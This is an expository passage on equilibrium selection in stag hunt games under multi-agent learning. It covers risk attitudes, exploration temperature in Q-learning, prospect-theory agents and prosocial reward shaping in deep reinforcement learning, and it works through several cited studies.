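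Once both players are content, the two outcomes are equally hard to leave, because each player experiments with probability ε² per round whatever the payoff. An experiment changes the actions, both players reconsider their moods, and usually the random search starts again. The long-run difference therefore comes from how easily the players settle at each outcome. With n players, the chance that all become content together at an outcome is ε raised to the power (n − total payoff), because the individual probabilities multiply. The exponent is smallest, and the chance highest, where the total payoff is largest, so as ε shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time there.

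Mistake counting used only the losses from switching, regardless of how good joint hunting was. Under the mood rule, players instead settle according to the payoff they get, and the loss from deviating alone has no effect. As a result, the rule can select outcomes that aren't equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn 3 if they cooperate and only 1 if they both defect. If a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6, and the rule selects it. This works only while everyone follows the rule, since a player who started choosing better replies to the other's action would defect. The proof also requires that every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

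The drawback is that learning is slow. The odds of foraging relative to hunting fall roughly in proportion to ε^0.4, so hunting clearly dominates only when ε is tiny. But at ε = 0.0001, two content players experiment only once in about 50 million rounds, so a pair that settled on foraging by chance would stay there for about that long.

### Carrying a rule into games with several stages

Most reinforcement learning tasks involve a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation the players face next. Game theorists call these *stochastic games*. Many algorithms for them are proven to reach an equilibrium, but usually the proof doesn't establish which one. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) give a general way to extend the selection results for one-shot games to stochastic games.

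The method uses a *critic* to estimate the action values, which are the total rewards each player can expect, given the situation and the combination of actions, from then on. An *actor* treats the values in each situation as the payoffs of a separate one-shot game and applies a rule such as log-linear learning or the mood rule to that game.

At the last stage, the action values are the rewards, so the rule selects the same outcome as in a one-shot game. The average result feeds into the values one stage earlier, so the payoffs there keep shifting while the actor learns. Standard proofs assume fixed payoffs, but Zhang and colleagues show that because the values converge, long-run behaviour is the same as if they had been fixed at their limits from the start. Repeating the argument backwards stage by stage shows that the rule selects the same kind of outcome in the whole game as in a one-shot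 game. Log-linear learning leads to the policy with the highest potential, and the mood rule to the one with the highest total reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on a stag hunt with two stages. Two players who choose stag at both stages receive 3.75 each, while players who both choose hare receive 1 each. Always choosing stag is payoff-dominant, and always choosing hare is risk-dominant. They ran each rule 100 times for 10,000 updates, starting from random choice. Play concentrated on hare under log-linear learning and on stag under the mood rule. Both used the same game and critic, so the difference comes from the actor's rule alone.

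Log-linear learning finds the best joint policy when all players receive the same reward, because that shared reward is then the potential the rule maximises. In the stag hunt, it ends at hare because a player who hunts stag alone can lose while the partner does not.

Zhang and colleagues don't establish how fast their method converges, and they say it uses samples inefficiently. Players must also see one another's actions, and the critic stores a value for every combination of those actions. With ten players and two actions each, that is 1,024 values per player in each situation, compared with 2 if the player tracked only its own actions. A two-player game with two stages doesn't test these limitations.

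### How attitudes to risk move the threshold

Players who choose better replies and make ordinary mistakes can still settle on hunting if they like risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the expected payoff with the *entropic risk measure*. It converts an uncertain payoff R into the sure payoff that a player would accept in exchange. With θ for the player's attitude to risk, the measure is

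(1/θ) × log E[e^(θR)]

where E denotes the expected value. For small θ this is close to the average plus θ/2 times the variance. A positive θ gives more weight to good results and describes a risk-seeking player, a negative θ describes a risk-averse one, and at θ = 0 only the average counts. The hunting threshold becomes

p*(θ) = (e^(θm) − e^(θg)) / ((e^(θh) − e^(θc)) + (e^(θm) − e^(θg)))

This is the old formula with each payoff x replaced by e^(θx). For 20 players of the running example it gives:

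| θ | Threshold | Mistakes to leave "all hunt" | Mistakes to leave "all forage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.99 | 1 | 19 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 2 | 18 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 9 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 17 | 3 |

The stochastically stable outcome changes where the threshold crosses one half, at θ ≈ 0.66. A player with this θ has quite a strong taste for risk and would value a coin toss between 2 and −3 as highly as a sure 1, although the toss loses 0.5 on average. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in a large enough population, every game in which one equilibrium pays more and the other has the better worst case has exactly one such critical value. The value depends on the type of mistake. Under log-linear choice, where mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, the outcome in the running example changes only at θ ≈ 0.96.

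Attitudes to risk make no difference if the equilibrium with the higher payoff also has the better worst case. Suppose joint hunting yields 4, joint foraging 2, hunting alone 1 and foraging beside a hunter 0. Hunting then has both the higher joint payoff and the higher minimum payoff, and populations select it at every value of θ. Stag hunts in which a forager is always safer than a lone hunter never meet this condition.

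With more than two actions, exact critical values are harder to find, but Mohammadi and colleagues give a sufficient threshold. Let δ be the gap between the best joint payoff and the most that any other action can earn. If θ exceeds (log 2)/δ, a large enough population selects the best equilibrium. In the running example, δ = 1, so the threshold is 0.69, slightly above the exact critical value of 0.66.

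These results concern the limit of rare mistakes, but short simulations showed a similar shift. Two populations, each with 100 players, played a game in which they preferred different equilibria. Players in the first population earned 7 at their preferred equilibrium, 1 if they chose its action and the other side did not, and 4 whenever they chose the other action. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 250 simulations of 1,500 revisions at each setting. As the first population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at its preferred equilibrium. The change occurred near the point where the mistake counts were equal.

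The theorems assume that everyone in a population has the same, unchanging attitude to risk. This is easier to arrange for programs than for people, and risk aversion explained little of how students played in the experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues. Mohammadi and colleagues present their result as a formal explanation of experiments in which risk-seeking reinforcement learners coordinated more often on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

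## Q-learning agents: the effect of exploration and of attitudes to risk

Most players in the models so far know the payoffs and can see what others do, or at least a sample of it. A Q-learning agent doesn't need either kind of information. It keeps a running estimate of what each of its actions earns and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Whether two such agents end up hunting or foraging can depend on how often they try the action with the lower estimate and on how they value uncertain rewards.

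### Estimates, temperature and rest points

In a stag hunt that two agents play over and over, each agent stores one number per action, Q(hunt) and Q(forage). After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it updates that action's number:

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one reward moves the estimate. If α = 0.1 and Q(hunt) = 2, an agent that hunts alone and gets −3 lowers its estimate to 1.5.

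An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate might never find out that the other one had become better. Under *Boltzmann exploration*, it therefore picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T is in the same units as the payoffs. The formula is that of log-linear learning with β = 1/T, so the agent's choices become more random as T rises. With two actions, the probability of hunting is

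1 / (1 + e^(−(Q(hunt) − Q(forage)) / T))

A log-linear player responds to what the partner is doing at that moment, while a Q-learner responds to an average of past rewards.

Suppose the partner in the running example hunts with probability q. The agent's estimates then settle near the average rewards, which are 5q − 3 for hunting and 1 for foraging, so it hunts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(5q − 4)/T)). When both agents respond to each other in this way and neither probability changes any more, they are at a *rest point*, which economists call a *quantal response equilibrium*. Each player favours the better action but sometimes takes the worse one, and its choices reflect the other player's errors. As T falls to zero, the rest points approach the Nash equilibria.

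In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) prove that two agents with two actions each always settle at a rest point rather than cycling, at any temperature above zero. They assume that each agent averages over many plays between small updates, which removes most of the randomness from learning.

### The temperature at which hunting collapses

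If both agents have the same temperature and hunt equally often, a rest point of the running example solves

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(5p − 4)/T))

At low temperatures this equation has three solutions:

| T | Mostly hunting | Dividing point | Mostly foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | above 0.999 | 0.83 | below 10^−17 |
| 0.20 | 0.992 | 0.88 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 0.25 | 0.963 | 0.93 | 10^−7 |
| 0.30 | none | none | 2 × 10^−6 |
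| 1 | none | none | 0.02 |
| 10 | none | none | 0.46 |

The middle solution is unstable. Agents that start out hunting more often than this end up mostly hunting, and agents that start below it end up foraging. The middle solution equals the hunting threshold of 0.8 at T = 0 and rises with temperature. Exploration therefore narrows the basin of hunting from 0.2 to 0.12 at T = 0.2 and to 0.07 at T = 0.25. Two agents that start with equal estimates for both actions hunt half the time, which is too little to reach the hunting outcome at any of these temperatures.

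The upper two solutions meet and vanish at T ≈ 0.255. Just below that temperature the agents hunt about 95 per cent of the time, and just above it they hunt less than once in a million rounds. Kianercy and Galstyan derive the condition for this point, which in the present notation is p(1 − p) = T / ((h − c) + (m − g)). At this point, a small drop in how often one agent hunts causes an equal drop in the other's hunting, and beyond it each drop causes a larger one.

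For example, suppose two agents always hunt. The temperature then rises to 0.3, and each agent repeatedly adjusts to the other's latest probability of hunting. That probability falls from 1 to 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.87, 0.75, 0.31 and then 0.0003. The first drop comes from exploration alone, since even with a partner that always hunts, an agent would hunt only 97 per cent of the time. The later drops occur because each agent's exploration makes hunting less profitable for the other.

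Lowering the temperature again does not restore hunting. Both agents now hunt far less than 80 per cent of the time, so hunting yields a lower average reward than foraging, and less exploration only makes them forage more consistently. A pair that hunted at T = 0.2 can therefore forage at T = 0.2 after a period at T = 0.3.

In milder versions of the game, the hunting rest point survives more exploration. With g = −1 it lasts until T ≈ 0.32. With g = 0, where neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, there is no jump. As T rises, both agents move gradually towards hunting half the time, which they reach at T = 0.5. When T is lowered again, they can settle on either equilibrium.

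Kianercy and Galstyan find that in most coordination games the rest point that remains under high exploration is the one near the risk-dominant equilibrium. In their stag hunt, that is the equilibrium where both agents hunt. Each agent gets 6 if both hunt and 2 if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the forager gets 3. Hunting is therefore the better choice when the other agent hunts with probability above 0.4. A pair stuck on foraging would switch to hunting if both agents explored at a temperature above about 0.73, and they would keep hunting after the temperature was lowered.

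### One agent's exploration is enough

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show why the agents cannot return to hunting gradually. In the running example, an agent at a rest point hunts more than half the time only if hunting is the better action, which requires its partner to hunt more than 80 per cent of the time. The partner is then also hunting more than half the time, so the first agent must hunt more than 80 per cent of the time too. At every rest point, therefore, either both agents hunt more than 80 per cent of the time or both hunt less than half the time, even if they have different temperatures.

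Extreme exploration pushes an agent towards choosing its two actions with equal probability, which belongs to the lower group. When exploration falls again, the agents stay in the lower group and end up foraging. Leonardos and Piliouras conclude that if either agent explores enough, the pair ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium, wherever it started and whatever the other agent's exploration policy.

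In the running example, if agent 2 hardly explores, it hunts as long as agent 1 hunts more than 80 per cent of the time. If agent 2 hunts reliably, agent 1 hunts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/T)), where T is agent 1's exploration temperature. This probability drops below 0.8 when T exceeds about 0.72. Agent 2 then switches to foraging, and agent 1 soon does too. This temperature is almost three times the one that ends hunting when both agents explore. Agent 1's exploration cannot move the pair from foraging to hunting, because even unlimited exploration only makes agent 1 hunt half the time, which is too little for agent 2 to join in.

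Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a stag hunt that pays 3 for joint hunting, 1.5 for joint foraging, 2 for foraging beside a hunter and 0 for hunting alone, so the threshold is 0.6. They used two exploration schedules. One starts high and falls steadily to zero, and the other starts low, peaks halfway through and then falls to zero. Every combination of the two schedules led to foraging.

They also prove that exploration can reduce the agents' payoffs by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, in a game where the payoffs are 2M for joint hunting, 2M − 1 for foraging beside a hunter, 2 for joint foraging and 0 for hunting alone, the threshold is 2/3 whatever the value of M. A temporary burst of exploration can therefore reduce each agent's payoff from 2M to 2. If the payoff for hunting alone is 1.5 instead, the threshold is 1/3, and the same burst can raise the payoff of each agent in a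 foraging pair from 2 to 2M. The size of the prize does not affect where the agents end up, just as it did not affect the mistake counts of the 1993 models.

### When the two agents lean in opposite directions

The result requires both agents' thresholds to lie on the same side of one half. Leonardos and Piliouras describe this as having aligned interests, which is slightly misleading because two agents can both prefer joint hunting and still fail the condition. For example, if one agent loses far more than the other by hunting alone, their thresholds could be 0.8 and 0.33. When both agents face the same payoffs, as in the standard stag hunt, the condition holds unless the threshold is exactly one half.

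It fails in Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different equilibrium. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version, agents 1 and 2 get 1.5 and 1 respectively if both choose the first action, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Agent 1 prefers the first action if its partner takes it more than 40 per cent of the time, while agent 2 prefers it only if its partner takes it more than 67 per cent of the time. If its partner chooses at random, agent 1 therefore favours the first action and agent 2 the second.

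The second action is risk-dominant here, but exploration does not reliably lead to it. In two simulations that differed only in agent 2's exploration schedule, the pair ended at different equilibria. Judging by the payoffs, the outcome seems to depend on which agent stops exploring first. If both explore heavily and agent 1 stops first, it settles on its favourite action while agent 2 is still choosing almost at random, and agent 2 then does best to follow. If agent 2 stops first, the pair ends at agent 2's favourite.

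The exploration schedule also affects the outcome in games with more actions, even when heavy exploration removes the effect of the starting point. Leonardos and Piliouras ran a game with ten actions per agent from 100 starting points, one near each combination of actions. After a period of heavy exploration, all 100 runs reached the outcome with the highest potential, which was 10. When agent 2 explored less, all 100 runs ended at a different outcome with a potential of 9.56, including those that had started near the best outcome.

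### The same choice rule with a different long run

Raising and then lowering the exploration temperature T of two Q-learners in a symmetric two-action game leads them to the outcome that stochastic stability predicts. Without the heating, they can settle on the other outcome. At T = 0.2, for example, Q-learners who start out hunting stay at the upper rest point, where they hunt 99 per cent of the time. In the long run, however, two log-linear players with the matching β of 5 are about three million times as likely to be foraging together as hunting together.

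Leonardos and Piliouras's analysis helps explain the gap. They show that Q-learning always increases the sum of the game's potential and a bonus for randomness, and that this bonus grows with the temperature. The agents climb to a nearby peak of this sum and stop there, even if another peak is higher. Log-linear players keep making mistakes that eventually carry them to the highest peak. For Q-learners, raising the temperature removes the hunting peak, so they climb to foraging instead.

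A Q-learner that updates after every play can also have bad luck, and the learning rate determines how much this matters. Suppose an agent at the T = 0.2 hunting rest point values hunting at 1.96 and foraging at 1. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, three hunts in a row beside a forager make foraging look better. An agent in a foraging pair values hunting at about −3 and would need 16 successful hunts in a row before hunting looked better. With α = 0.01, these switches take 22 and 161 hunts. The asymmetry of the 1993 models therefore remains, and a lower learning rate makes a convention more stable, much as a larger population did. Over an ordinary training run, a pair with a low learning rate and a low temperature will probably stay where its initial policy put it.

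### Risk-averse learners on a grid

Changing how an agent values uncertain rewards moves the threshold itself. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained agents that combine quantal responses with aversion to the risk that their partner acts unexpectedly. The agents estimate the value of every combination of actions in each situation. They then play an approximate equilibrium of the resulting one-shot game, in which each agent evaluates its uncertainty about its partner using the entropic risk measure or a similar rule.

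Their stag hunt takes place on a 9 × 9 grid and lasts 75 steps. Stags lie in the corners and hares near the places where the agents start. An agent picks up a resource by walking over it, and two adjacent agents can interact if each carries one. If both carry stags, each gets a reward of 4, and if both carry hares, each gets 2. If one carries a stag and the other a hare, the agent with the hare gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Both then return to a starting place and can collect again.

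After 5,000 training episodes, the least risk-averse pairs chose stag and earned a combined return near 60 per episode. The most risk-averse pairs chose hare and earned near 20. Baseline agents without risk aversion, which played either quantal responses or a Nash equilibrium of each estimated game, also converged on stag, with returns in between.

Gonzales and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant outcome, but with these payoffs the threshold is one half, so neither outcome is risk-dominant. On the payoffs alone, the baselines' choice of stag therefore doesn't contradict stochastic stability. Even slight risk aversion breaks the tie in favour of hare. Under the entropic measure the threshold becomes 1/(1 + e^(2θ)), which is 0.73 at θ = −0.5 and 0.88 at θ = −1. The switch to hare agrees with the effect that Mohammadi and colleagues derived for populations.

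Stags take longer to reach in the grid, which the payoff table does not capture. This should favour hare, yet stag pairs earned about three times as much as hare pairs, although the payoffs differ only by a factor of two. Hare pairs must have completed fewer interactions or mismatched more often, so strong risk aversion seems to have hurt them in ways other than their choice of prey. The paper is also inconsistent about the risk parameter τ. Its experiments treat a small τ as strong risk aversion, but its formula for entropic risk makes it weak. The returns fit the first reading, since pairs with large τ behaved like the risk-neutral baselines.

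Gonzales and colleagues then tested each agent with a partner that sometimes abandoned its policy and repeated a fixed action, such as moving in one direction. Hare pairs kept most of their undisturbed return at every rate of disruption, while stag pairs lost a large share of theirs. However, a stag pair that starts near 60 would have to lose two thirds of its return before earning less than an undisturbed hare pair.

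Risk aversion gave more protection in a second environment, Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a small kitchen and earn rewards by making and delivering soup. When paired with the partner they had trained with, all the risk-averse variants earned about the same returns as the risk-neutral quantal responders. When a partner repeated a fixed action 30 per cent of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return, compared with less than 40 per cent for both baselines. All the stag hunt experiments used a single random seed, so they don't show how often a given attitude to risk leads to stag or hare.

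### Learners who judge rewards against a reference point

The entropic measure keeps risk aversion fixed, but a person's attitude to a gamble may depend on what they are used to. In *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on human choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

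In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) pair ordinary Q-learners with agents that follow prospect theory. They use the usual parameter values, which make a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. One kind of prospect-theory agent learns the value of each combination of actions and keeps a belief about what its partner will do. Its reference point starts at 0. In one version, this point moves 5 per cent of the way towards the agent's latest reward after each round, and in another it follows the partner's rewards.

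Their stag hunt pays 3 for joint hunting, 1 for joint foraging, 2 for foraging beside a hunter and 0 for hunting alone, so an agent that maximises its average reward has a threshold of one half. Applying their prospect-theory formulas to a single round of this game gives a different threshold for each reference point:

| Reference point | Hunting threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
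| 3 | 0.34 |

Agents used to joint foraging have a reference point near 1, so they treat hunting alone as a loss and need to be 83 per cent sure that their partner will hunt before they do. For agents used to joint hunting, the reference point is near 3 and foraging is a certain loss. They would rather risk a larger loss for a chance of losing nothing, so they hunt even if their partner is more likely to forage. An adaptive reference point therefore strengthens whichever convention the pair already has and makes the choice of convention depend more on the first rounds.

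Waldner and colleagues also include an agent that is given the payoffs and doesn't learn. For each of its own actions, it works out the partner's best reply and then chooses the action with the better result. In a stag hunt this agent always hunts, because it assumes that a partner will answer hunting with hunting and foraging with foraging, and so ignores the risk of hunting alone. An ordinary Q-learner facing it would earn 3 by hunting and 2 by foraging, so it would learn to hunt too.

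These attitudes matter less in games with only one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, almost all of Waldner and colleagues' pairings settled on mutual defection. In one exception, a learner whose reference point followed its partner's rewards kept cooperating about 10 per cent of the time.

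## Deep reinforcement learners rewarded for a partner's gains

Exploration and attitudes to risk change how an agent learns from its own payoffs, but a designer can also change the agent's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave agents part of their partner's payoff along with their own. They asked whether this leads pairs of learners to hunt, and whether changing only one agent is enough, since a designer may not control the other.

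Their agents learn by *policy gradient*. Unlike a Q-learner, a policy-gradient agent directly adjusts its action probabilities to raise its expected reward. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities from the agent's current observation, which can be the raw pixels on a screen. Each agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is learning too.

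### A threshold that falls with prosociality

An agent with prosociality α receives the reward

U = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at α = 0.5 it weighs both payoffs equally, and at α = 1 it ignores its own. When both agents hunt or both forage, they earn the same, so α makes no difference. It matters only when they mismatch. If the partner hunts with probability p, the expected rewards are:

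- hunting: p × h + (1 − p) × ((1 − α)g + αc)
- foraging: p × ((1 − α)c + αg) + (1 − p) × m

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the new hunting threshold:

p*(α) = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / ((h − c) + (m − g))

The denominator is the same as before, and the numerator falls as α rises because c is greater than g. In the running example, the threshold is 0.8 × (1 − α), so α = 0.5 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4. With that α, hunting alone counts as −1 instead of −3, because the partner's safe payoff of 1 offsets part of the loss. Foraging beside a hunter also counts as −1, instead of 1, because the agent shares its partner's loss from hunting alone.

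This is the core of Peysakhovich and Lerer's Theorem 1, which states that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either agent's prosociality. The theorem also states that if one agent's α is high enough, the pair always ends up hunting. The threshold reaches zero at

α = (m − g) / (c − g)

From that point on, hunting is at least as good for the agent as not hunting, whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner paired with a reliable hunter learns to hunt too. In Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt, where c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0, the required α is 2/3. In the running example c equals m, so the required α is 1, which means the agent gives no weight to its own payoff.

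Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly keep α at or below 0.5. An agent in that range accepts a loss only if its partner gains more than it loses. In any part of a game that isn't a stag hunt, a more selfless agent might accept a loss larger than its partner's gain. So for the running example, the useful part of the theorem is the wider basin, not the guarantee.

(A footnote in the paper reverses the definition of risk dominance. It calls hunting risk-dominant when p* is above one half, which is where foraging is. The theorem and its proof don't depend on the footnote.)

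### Two prosocial agents share one payoff

If both agents have α = 0.5, each receives the average of the two payoffs, so their rewards are always identical. Both get h if they hunt, m if they forage and (c + g)/2 if they mismatch. Their common threshold is

p*(0.5) = (m − (c + g)/2) / (h + m − c − g)

This threshold is below one half when 2m − c − g < h + m − c − g, which simplifies to m < h. That holds in every stag hunt, so hunting is always risk-dominant for two such agents, however bad it is to hunt alone. Even if g = −100 in the running example, the threshold is just under 0.5.

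Risk dominance and payoff dominance now both select joint hunting, so the evolutionary results favour it. In a population of 20 players with a threshold of 0.4, it takes 12 mistakes to leave "all hunt" and 8 to leave "all forage". When the players are selfish, it takes 4 and 16. Log-linear learning also selects joint hunting, because the agents share one reward.

However, foraging remains an equilibrium, because if the partner forages, hunting still counts as −1 and foraging as 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes more generally that a common payoff removes any conflict over the objective, but agents that learn separately still have to select the same optimum. If both agents start out hunting less than 40 per cent of the time, they will learn to forage, even though they receive the same reward.

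### What one prosocial agent can do

When only one agent is prosocial, the agents have different thresholds. Under Harsanyi and Selten's rule, which compares products of losses, hunting is risk-dominant if the thresholds add up to less than 1, and foraging is risk-dominant if they add up to more than 1.

The same sum decides where policy-gradient learning ends if both agents start by hunting half the time and average out the randomness in their rewards. Suppose one agent hunts with probability x and its partner with probability y. In the running example, the gradient changes the log-odds of the first agent's hunting at a rate proportional to

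5 × x × (1 − x) × (y − p*)

An agent therefore becomes more likely to hunt as long as its partner's hunting probability is above the agent's own threshold. When a selfish agent is paired with a fully prosocial one, their thresholds are 0.8 and 0.4. Both start with a hunting probability of 0.5, so the prosocial agent slowly moves towards hunting. The selfish agent moves towards foraging about three times as fast, because 0.5 is further from its threshold. Its hunting probability soon drops below 0.4, and the prosocial agent then starts moving towards foraging too. The table gives the outcome for three values of g.

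| g | Selfish threshold | Threshold at α = 0.5 | Both selfish | One prosocial | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | tie | hunt | hunt |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | forage | tie | hunt |
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | forage | forage | hunt |

At g = −3, one agent would need an α above 0.75 to bring its selfish partner along from an even start.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this game with h = 2 and c = m = 1, varying g and both agents' prosociality. For each setting, they trained 300 pairs from random starting policies for 400 rounds and measured their behaviour in the last 50. Selfish pairs did poorly, and the penalty for hunting alone affected how often pairs learned to hunt. Prosocial pairs hunted more often, and making one agent prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial. One prosocial agent also improved the results in an earlier version of the experiment, in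 which agents trained for 2,000 rounds and took a random action 5 per cent of the time.

The thresholds suggest that making one agent prosocial should work nearly as well as making both prosocial only when the penalty for hunting alone isn't too large. Random starting policies and random rewards would blur this boundary but not remove it, because some pairs start out hunting more than half the time. At g = −3, a designer who controls both agents has good reason to make both prosocial.

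### Groups of five

Peysakhovich and Lerer next put five agents on a network. Each agent chose one action per round, played it against all its neighbours and received the average payoff. A prosocial agent's reward included the others' average payoff rather than their sum, because a sum over many agents would outweigh its own payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 100 groups in each setting.

In a star network, one agent in the centre is linked to four others, which have no other links. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group learned to hunt. When all five agents were linked to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

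The results differ because the prosocial agent accounts for a different share of the other agents' encounters in each network. An outer agent in the star meets only the centre, so if the centre always hunts, the outer agent does best to hunt too. In the fully connected network, the prosocial agent is only one of each selfish agent's four neighbours. If it always hunts and the other three hunt half the time, each selfish agent meets a hunter with probability 0.625, below the running example's threshold of 0.8. A prosocial outer agent in the star should also have little effect, because only a quarter of the centre's encounters are with it.

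Coordination was harder still in the weakest-link game, where groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when all the agents were prosocial and the payoff from joint effort was high. A version with two actions and the running example's payoffs shows why. Suppose a hunt succeeds only if all five agents join. A selfish agent should hunt if the chance that all four others hunt is above 0.8, and an agent with α = 0.5 should hunt if it is above 0.4. If the others act independently, halving this threshold lowers the probability with which each must hunt only from about 0.95 to about 0.80. If agents start at even odds, all four others hunt together only one time in sixteen, far below even the 0.4 threshold.

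### Hunting and harvesting on a grid

Hunting is a single action in a matrix game, but in most environments an agent has to discover a sequence of moves before it can hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer built three games on a 5 × 5 grid and adapted a fourth from the Atari game Pong. In each game, they compared pairs with zero, one or two prosocial agents and varied how much an agent risked by trying to cooperate.

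**Markov Stag Hunt.** The grid holds a stag and two plants. An agent gets 1 point for stepping on a plant. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each gets 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone loses g points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, though it can't catch one that keeps moving away.

In **Harvest**, young plants appear at random and later mature, lasting 20 time steps on average. Picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point. Picking a mature plant gives each agent 2 points, whoever picks it. Both agents therefore score more if they both wait, but an agent that waits risks its partner picking the plant while it is young. Peysakhovich and Lerer raised this risk by keeping plants young for longer.

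In Escalation, each agent gets 1 point whenever both step onto the marked square together, and the next square then lights up. If one agent breaks off, the game ends and the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.

In Escalation Pong, both players get 1 point whenever either hits the ball. If one misses, the other receives a penalty that grows with the number of hits so far. The agents learned to play from the screen image alone, over the course of 380,000 games.

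The broad pattern of the matrix game held in all four. Selfish pairs coordinated less as the risk rose, and prosocial rewards helped pairs reach the better outcomes. The benefit was smallest in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at extremely high risk.

In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can settle on many different streak lengths. In the other two games, the policies that matter are always or never hunting in Markov Stag Hunt, and always or never waiting in Harvest. Escalation on the grid is like a series of stag hunts with rising thresholds. If the penalty equals the streak length T and agents consider only the next step, each gets 1 if both continue, and an agent that continues alone loses T. A selfish agent then does better by continuing only if the probability that its partner will continue is above T/(1 + T), which is 0.5 after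 one step, 0.8 after four and 0.9 after nine. For fully prosocial agents (α = 0.5), the threshold is half as high, at 0.25, 0.4 and 0.45, and always stays below 0.5.

### Why one agent was enough in Harvest but not with the stag

A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what the agents experience while their policies are still nearly random.

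In Harvest, agents that move at random often step on mature plants, so they soon learn that these are worth more. If one agent waits, its partner can easily learn to wait too. The reward formula also makes waiting safer. An agent with α = 0.5 gets half a point for a young plant whichever of the two picks it, so it loses nothing if its partner takes a plant that it left to grow. The only risk is that the plant dies before anyone picks it.

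A prosocial agent still loses g/2 if it steps on the stag alone, which happens often early in training. The stag follows the nearest agent, so that agent tends to meet it first, and the hunt succeeds only if the other agent happens to move onto the same square at the same moment. The chased agent therefore learns that stags are dangerous, even if it is prosocial. When both agents are prosocial, each also loses when the stag gores its partner, which gives each a reason to join the other on the stag's square.

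Joint hunts can be rare. As a rough estimate, if the stag's movements are ignored and each agent is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, an agent that steps on the stag finds its partner there only one time in 25. With a reward of 5 for a joint hunt, the average reward for stepping on the stag is then negative if g is above about 0.21 for a selfish agent, or about 0.42 for an agent with α = 0.5. In the matrix game, a partner that acts at random joins the hunt half the time.

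Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a stag that runs away. The agents never learned to hunt, because while exploring they were unlikely to step on the stag at the same time. The reward for a joint hunt can't influence learning if the agents almost never receive it, and giving each agent a share of its partner's reward doesn't make them receive it more often.

Policies that nobody uses at either equilibrium can therefore determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In Harvest, the time plants spend young doesn't affect what two patient agents or two impatient agents earn, but it changes what random policies earn, as g does in the matrix game. Peysakhovich and Lerer expect the design of the neural network to matter too, since it makes some policies easier to learn than others, but they didn't test this.

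### When a prosocial agent loses

In a stag hunt, both agents rank the equilibria in the same order, so an agent that helps its partner towards the better one also helps itself. Prosocial agents can do badly in other games or with other partners.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit an agent that is rewarded for its partner's gains. With the payoffs of the earlier example (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), an agent with α = 0.5 gets a reward of 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting if its partner cooperates, and 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting if its partner defects. The agent therefore always cooperates, and a selfish partner learns to defect, which gives the partner a payoff of 5 and the agent 0, less than the 1 each that two selfish agents would get.

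*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when one language-model agent's reward was the sum of both agents' payoffs, training led to an equilibrium in which that agent cooperated and its opponent defected. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed agents with a defence against this. Their agents start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and later try to return to mutual cooperation.

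Even in the stag hunt, an agent rewarded for its partner's gains can lose out if the partner doesn't adapt. Suppose the partner in the running example hunts 60 per cent of the time whatever the agent does. Foraging then pays the agent 1 on average and hunting pays it 0. An agent with α = 0.5 hunts anyway, because 60 per cent is above its threshold of 0.4. This earns the partner 3 more per round, so the pair is better off, but the agent never recovers its loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend selfish play against partners that can't learn to hunt.

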